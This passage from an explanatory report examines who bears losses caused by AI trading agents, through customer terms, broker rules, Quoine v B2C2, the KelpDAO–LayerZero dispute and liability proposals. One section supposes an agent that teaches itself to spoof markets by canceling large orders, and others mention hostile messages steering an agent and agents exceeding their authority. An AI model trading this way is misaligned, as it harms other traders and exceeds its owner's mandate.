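The registry also accepts numbers far outside any normal rating scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The standard warns against averaging all reviews and leaves the filtering to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems it relies on don't exist yet. An owner choosing an agent should look for independent tests and a known operator rather than rely on these ratings.

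### People outside the arrangement

An agent can harm people who never agreed to use it. Knight's faulty orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. The KelpDAO theft trapped the deposits of Aave lenders who had nothing to do with the bridge. Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent's trades could affect outsiders in the same ways.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them, but these rarely described how an affected person would be notified or could challenge the agent's action. Only two of the 63 clearly described a way to repair a mistake. One clearly described a way to challenge a decision, but it concerned AI design in general rather than a working agent.

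The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main classification. The systems may also have safeguards that their public documents omit. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap in public documentation, but it doesn't show how many deployed agents lack these safeguards.

According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected person needs to know which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organization is responsible and how to request a correction. They don't need the whole log, which could expose the owner's finances. An identifier for the action lets the person make a complaint without access to the agent's app.

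On an exchange, traders usually don't know who is on the other side of a trade, so a complaint has to go through the exchange. Some exchanges have error-trade policies that let them cancel or adjust obvious mistakes. Blockchain trades normally have no equivalent, and the affected person may have only the other party's wallet address. An agent's owner could publish a contact address alongside the agent's registered identity and have a person answer complaints. The agent's chat may be useless for complaints. Robinhood's employee agreement, for example, warns that its agent doesn't log them or pass them on.

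The owner should keep the records long enough for outsiders to notice a problem and complain. Once someone complains, the owner should keep the relevant records until the dispute ends, even past the normal deletion date.

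## Deciding who bears a loss

Good records can show which program caused a loss but may not settle who has to pay for it. An AI agent has no money of its own and nobody can sue it, so the loss falls on a person or a company. The owner's contracts usually determine which one, unless a law overrides them.

### What customers agree to

Robinhood tells customers who connect an outside agent that the agent's investment decisions count as their own and that they "assume all risk" for its trades. It expects them to monitor the account but warns that an agent's strategy may be hard to stop in real time.

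Coinbase makes the customer "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing" an agent's trades, transfers and account changes. But its general MCP connection lets an agent place orders that nobody has reviewed. A customer could argue that they never authorized an order they didn't see. Coinbase would probably reply that the customer authorized it by giving the agent permission to trade.

These terms deal mainly with the agent's mistakes and are less clear about the company's own. Suppose the owner sets a $500 cap and Coinbase's server wrongly accepts an order it had valued at $5,000. The agent made a mistake, but a control that Coinbase says it enforces also failed. The owner probably has a better claim than if they had set no cap, although Coinbase's general user agreement may limit what they can recover.

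Robinhood provided the tools, skills and interface for its built-in agent, and Anthropic ran the model. But Robinhood's agreement for employees who tested the agent made them responsible for every trade, even if the approval setting wasn't working. The agreement also excluded compensation for investment losses, as far as the law allows, but left testers' existing rights as customers in place. The terms for the public version may differ.

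### What the terms leave open

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an agent's orders mislead another trader, that trader may be able to sue the owner, the broker or the agent's developer, regardless of the terms the owner accepted when opening the account. Those terms could at most determine which of the three reimburses another.

A contract also doesn't determine whom a regulator can charge. In a July 2026 article on LexBlog, lawyers at Husch Blackwell wrote that Robinhood's "assume all risk" wording suggests the customer is responsible even for regulatory and criminal violations. But that wording can't release Robinhood from its own legal duties. Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules.

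Losses from fraud and theft are harder to assign. Courts generally refuse to enforce a term that excuses a company's own fraud, but most attackers are outsiders. If a thief copies the agent's login and trades with it, the owner can argue that the trades weren't the agent's. If a hostile message causes the real agent to make the same trades, the terms probably cover them. Logs that distinguish a stolen login from a misled agent could therefore decide who bears a large loss.

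Who bears the harm also affects how carefully companies build agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user, an agent provider and a platform that could block the agent. If users have an unconditional right to connect agents, the provider spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm. If the platform can block any agent, users and developers invest too little in useful automation. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, such as revocable access and auditable records, and letting them refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't estimate the effects at any real exchange.

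### Duties that stay with the broker

The US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to a securities exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker generally has to control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer's agent. The SEC's case against Knight Capital was its first under this rule.

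The rule protects the broker and the market more than the customer. An agent that spends an account's entire $10,000 on a bad stock may pass every required check, because the customer has the money and the price is normal. The rule covers only securities, so it generally doesn't apply to bitcoin or ether orders at a crypto exchange.

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) about AI agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their user intended, and about agent decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, record their actions and decide where a person must step in. The report is guidance and creates no new duties. It's also aimed at agents that brokers use in their own business, so it has little on agents that customers connect from outside.

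Two older legal definitions, "investment adviser" and "broker", could matter more to a customer. If an agent that recommends and places trades is giving "investment advice", some company may count as an investment adviser, with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The Husch Blackwell lawyers say it's unclear whether that would be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the software. It's also unclear when a company that lets software place orders becomes a broker. Robinhood states in its employee agreement that its agent is not an adviser, but a company can't determine its legal status by choosing a label. The lawyers expect the SEC to answer these questions case by case, perhaps after years of litigation.

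The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, had also left many questions unanswered by July 2026. In a December 2024 letter, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply when they use AI, but didn't explain how to apply the rules that depend on a person's intent.

The European Union has more detailed rules for automated trading. Under a 2014 law, MiFID II, investment firms that trade by algorithm need trading limits and a way to cancel all their orders at once. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must also ensure that those clients follow the market's rules. However, an ordinary retail app may not count as direct access, so these duties may not cover an agent connected to one.

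Product liability and claims for unjust profits are both poor ways around customer terms when the loss comes from trading. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold AI developers liable for defective designs, or to make them give up profits they gained unjustly at other people's expense. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, in products sold after December 9, 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. US courts often exclude purely financial loss from product liability too. Making a company give up unjust profits might recover its fee for a $10,000 trade, but probably not the $10,000.

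### Offenses that depend on intent

Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills, usually to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Honest traders also cancel many orders because prices change. Two traders can therefore leave identical records at the exchange even though only one of them planned to cancel and so committed the offense.

Courts have found intent behind automated orders before. In 2015, the trader Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted of spoofing in the US. He had commissioned a program that placed large orders and canceled them as soon as they were at risk of filling. The program's designer testified about what Coscia had asked for, so the jury could infer Coscia's intent from how the program was designed.

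An AI agent may manipulate prices without any person intending it to. Suppose an owner tells it to earn money by posting offers to buy and sell. It finds that large orders move the price in its favor, and it starts canceling them before they fill. Neither the owner nor the developer told it to do this. The model's written explanation might describe a plan to do so, but US law has no rule that treats a model's plan as a person's intent.

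This gap may be narrower than it looks, because one of the CFTC's rules against manipulation covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. An owner who reads an alert about suspicious order cancellations and lets the agent continue is in a much weaker position than one who had no warning. The developer could face a similar problem if tests revealed the behavior before release.

The Robinhood employee agreement makes the tester responsible for manipulative trading "regardless of whether you intended it". That may settle who pays if Robinhood incurs costs, but a prosecutor still has to prove intent.

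Regulators could instead judge an order by its effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already does this in civil cases, where an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. This closes the gap but could penalize accidents, such as when an AI market maker traded with itself in tests by Nandi and colleagues. A fine might persuade an owner to install an order check that prevents self-trading, but a criminal conviction for an accident would be hard to justify.

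### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract at an absurd price. Quoine ran a crypto exchange, and its own software posted many of the orders there. In April 2017, that software lost access to outside price data after Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and most of the orders disappeared. The exchange then treated some customers who traded with borrowed money as if they were running out of collateral, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price still available.

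The trading firm B2C2 used a program with a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for when it couldn't get enough market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. At the fallback price, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day without B2C2's consent, although its terms said that filled orders were irreversible.

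Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 knew it. The majority of the court reasoned that B2C2's program had no knowledge and always gave the same output for the same input, so they looked at what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed, and the court found that he hadn't meant to exploit a buyer's mistake. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades, and owed damages.

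One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts, and he considered the error obvious enough to justify the reversal. His approach may suit AI agents better, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the price. Under the majority's approach, a court would have to choose between the owner who gave a general instruction and the developer who built the agent, and neither may have thought about that price.

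The case also shows that an exchange may have no right to undo an agent's mistake. Quoine lost partly because its terms didn't let it reverse the trades, even at 250 times the market price. An owner should check whether an exchange's terms let it cancel obvious errors, how quickly a customer has to report one, and who decides. Courts outside Singapore don't have to follow the decision, but they may well consult it.

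### KelpDAO against LayerZero

Two service providers, KelpDAO and LayerZero, blamed each other for the KelpDAO theft. Attackers had fed false data to LayerZero's verifier, the only one that KelpDAO's bridge required. Either better security at LayerZero or a second, independent verifier could have prevented the loss, so knowing the cause doesn't settle who should pay.

The day after the theft, LayerZero blamed Kelp's choice of a single verifier and said it had recommended several. Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default. According to The Defiant, Kelp also published messages in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the setting. Unchained reports Kelp's claim that the companies discussed the integration in eight meetings and that LayerZero never raised the setting as a serious risk. An outside developer's review found that LayerZero's quickstart code relied on a single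 source of verification by default, which supports Kelp's claim about the default.

The figures Kelp cites support both sides. They show that a single verifier was common, but also that about 45% of LayerZero's active application contracts required two, which means many developers had chosen a safer setup.

LayerZero later changed its position, admitting in a May 8 apology that it "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions (LayerZero, 2026). Its May 18 incident report lists two failures: the application chose a single verifier, and the verifier's operator failed to protect its data sources. That operator was LayerZero Labs, so even by LayerZero's account, each company failed at something it was responsible for.

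According to the same report, Kelp once required two verifiers and then reduced the number to one. Kelp later alleged in a lawsuit that LayerZero directed it in March 2024 to copy another bridge's single-verifier setting. Both statements could be true. The blockchain can show which account made the change and when, but a court would need the companies' messages to learn why.

On September 24, 2026, Evercrest Technologies, the company behind KelpDAO, sued two LayerZero companies and their co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Evercrest alleges negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation, according to The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero, claims it endorsed setup* (2026). It says LayerZero told it in writing in February 2024 that there was "no problem" with the default setting. It also says LayerZero had warned another developer, USDT0, about the defaults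 but never warned Kelp. Pellegrino called the claim "meritless". No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026.

To win on misrepresentation, Evercrest has to show that LayerZero carelessly gave it misleading information, and that it reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. LayerZero can point to its public advice to use several verifiers. Evercrest can answer that a direct reply about Evercrest's bridge mattered more than general advice. British Columbia's Negligence Act lets the court divide the loss between them according to fault.

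Evercrest's own loss may be hard to measure. Outside contributors helped restore the stolen tokens' backing. According to the claim, users withdrew $650 million from KelpDAO, but that money belonged to them. Evercrest may have lost fees on it, its reputation and a planned stablecoin product.

The recovery fund helped people much sooner than a lawsuit could have. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that LayerZero contributed 10,000 ether, half as a donation and half as a loan to Aave. Contributions like this can reduce losses without settling who is legally at fault, but victims of future thefts can't count on receiving them.

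An audit might not have helped settle the blame either. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, notes that the verifier setting was outside the scope of all the project's audits. An owner who relies on a provider's default should ask for written confirmation that it suits the amount at risk, and keep the reply. "No problem" is a weak answer because it doesn't show which risks the provider considered.

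### One $10,000 loss under three proposals

Suppose an agent gets its prices from a tool server run by another company. An attacker takes over the server using a leaked password that its operator failed to replace, and makes it report that an obscure token is selling far below its value. The agent's developer didn't build in a second price source, so the agent accepts the report and spends the owner's entire $10,000 on the token. The token turns out to be worthless, and the attacker disappears with the money. The owner had set no spending cap, though a cap of $500 a day would have limited the loss to $500 if the owner had noticed within a day.

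*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law. The party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost should be liable. If several parties could reduce it, each should bear some of the risk, because a party that bears none has little reason to take care.

Here, the owner could have set a cap in a few minutes. The developer could have added a second price source, and the operator could have replaced the password, which would have protected all of its customers. Any of the three could have prevented the $9,500 loss above the cap, but only the developer and the operator could have prevented the loss of the first $500. If a court divided each part equally among those who could have prevented it, the owner would bear about $3,167, and the developer and the operator about $3,417 each.

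The main weakness of this approach is that the equal shares are arbitrary. A court would have to estimate what each precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, perhaps from the companies' own records. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using concrete evidence of this kind instead of trying to infer what an AI system "meant". For example, if the agent had already logged prices from this server as suspicious, a court would treat the developer as knowing about the risk. That could justify giving the developer a larger share, but it wouldn't determine an exact percentage.

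In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry that responsibility can disappear when one agent passes work to another, which passes it on again. They propose liability firebreaks, which are points agreed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. They recommend stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as trades.

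If the developer had accepted liability on the agent's behalf, it would owe the owner the full $10,000, even though the owner had set no cap. The developer might try to recover the money from the server's operator. If the agent had requested approval, and the owner had approved the purchase after seeing the same false price, the owner would bear the whole loss.

That second result is the best objection to the proposal. A company could avoid liability by sending the owner approval requests that the owner cannot judge. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn against keeping people in a process just to absorb blame. A firebreak therefore needs to give the owner useful information, such as a price from an independent source.

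If the developer is fully liable and one customer in 1,000 suffers this loss each year, the developer has to charge each customer at least $10 a year to cover it. A compulsory $500 cap reduces that to 50 cents, so a developer that accepts liability will probably insist on a cap. If the owner runs free, open-source agent software, there may be no company willing to accept liability.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the premise that an independent party can make promises only about its own behavior, so whoever receives a result is responsible for deciding whether to use it. Burgess states that if a tool returns a false answer, the agent is responsible for rejecting it. The agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility, especially after accepting terms that put the risk of using the tool on them.

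Under this principle, the owner bears the whole $10,000 loss by default. Burgess still holds providers responsible for serious bugs and allows negligence to change who is responsible, so the operator could bear part of the loss because of the leaked password. The developer might also owe something for failing to build reasonable safeguards.

The principle makes clear who should check a result, but it is less fair when checking is impossible, as it was for users of KelpDAO's bridge before the theft. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that making a person liable for harm they couldn't practically have prevented does nothing to deter it. In the example, this objection applies to liability for failing to detect the break-in, but not to liability for failing to set a cap.

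The principle also doesn't always identify one responsible party. Kelp's bridge accepted a false approval from LayerZero, whose verifier had accepted false data from its servers. Both the bridge and the verifier should have rejected what they received.

| Approach | Owner bears | Developer bears | Server operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best able to prevent the harm, with equal shares | About $3,167 | About $3,417 | About $3,417 |
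| Firebreak, with liability accepted by the developer | $0 | $10,000, before any claim against the operator | $0 at first |
| Firebreak, with the purchase approved by the owner | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Responsibility for accepting a result | $10,000, less any share moved for negligence | A share if its safeguards were unreasonable | A share if it was negligent |

The proposals disagree most about how much the owner's failure to set a cap matters. It counts against the owner when a court asks who could have prevented the harm, but it makes no difference once a developer has accepted full liability. Under Burgess's principle, the owner would initially bear the whole loss even if they had set a sensible cap, though the cap would have reduced that loss to $500.

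### Blame that falls on the agent itself

People may also blame the AI system, which can't pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault in several cases, first with the AI system as an option and then without it. In one case, three participants initially gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the system, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The study examines how jurors redistribute the AI's 15% once they can no longer assign fault to it.

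In the trading example, the owner is both user and victim, so the same split would give the owner 45% of the fault and the companies 40%. If the companies also take on the AI's 15%, the owner recovers $5,500. If the owner takes it on, they are 60% at fault and recover $4,000, or nothing in the many US states where a claimant who is mostly to blame can't collect. Owners therefore have a strong reason to keep evidence of their precautions, even simple ones such as a cap.

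### Making sure someone can pay

Winning a claim is of little use if the responsible company has no money or cannot be found. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with liability for the person or company behind an agent, then gradually moving toward compulsory insurance and deposits that pay for any damage. A deposit is quick to collect but may be far too small. If the hacked server's operator had deposited $2,000 and 50 customers each lost $10,000, each would receive $40 from the deposit.

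*How to Count AIs* proposes placing capable agents inside limited-liability companies, so that an injured person has an identifiable company to sue. The company's owners would normally risk only what they put in, although existing law could still hold them liable in many cases where they could have prevented the harm. But a company with almost no assets, like a small deposit, would not cover a large loss.

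Until such rules exist, an owner has to arrange protection before connecting the agent. For each paid tool, the contract should state who pays if the provider's security fails, the maximum payment, and how soon the owner must report a loss. A provider that limits its liability to one month's $20 fee offers almost no protection for a $10,000 account, so the owner should set the agent's spending cap as if nobody else will cover a loss.
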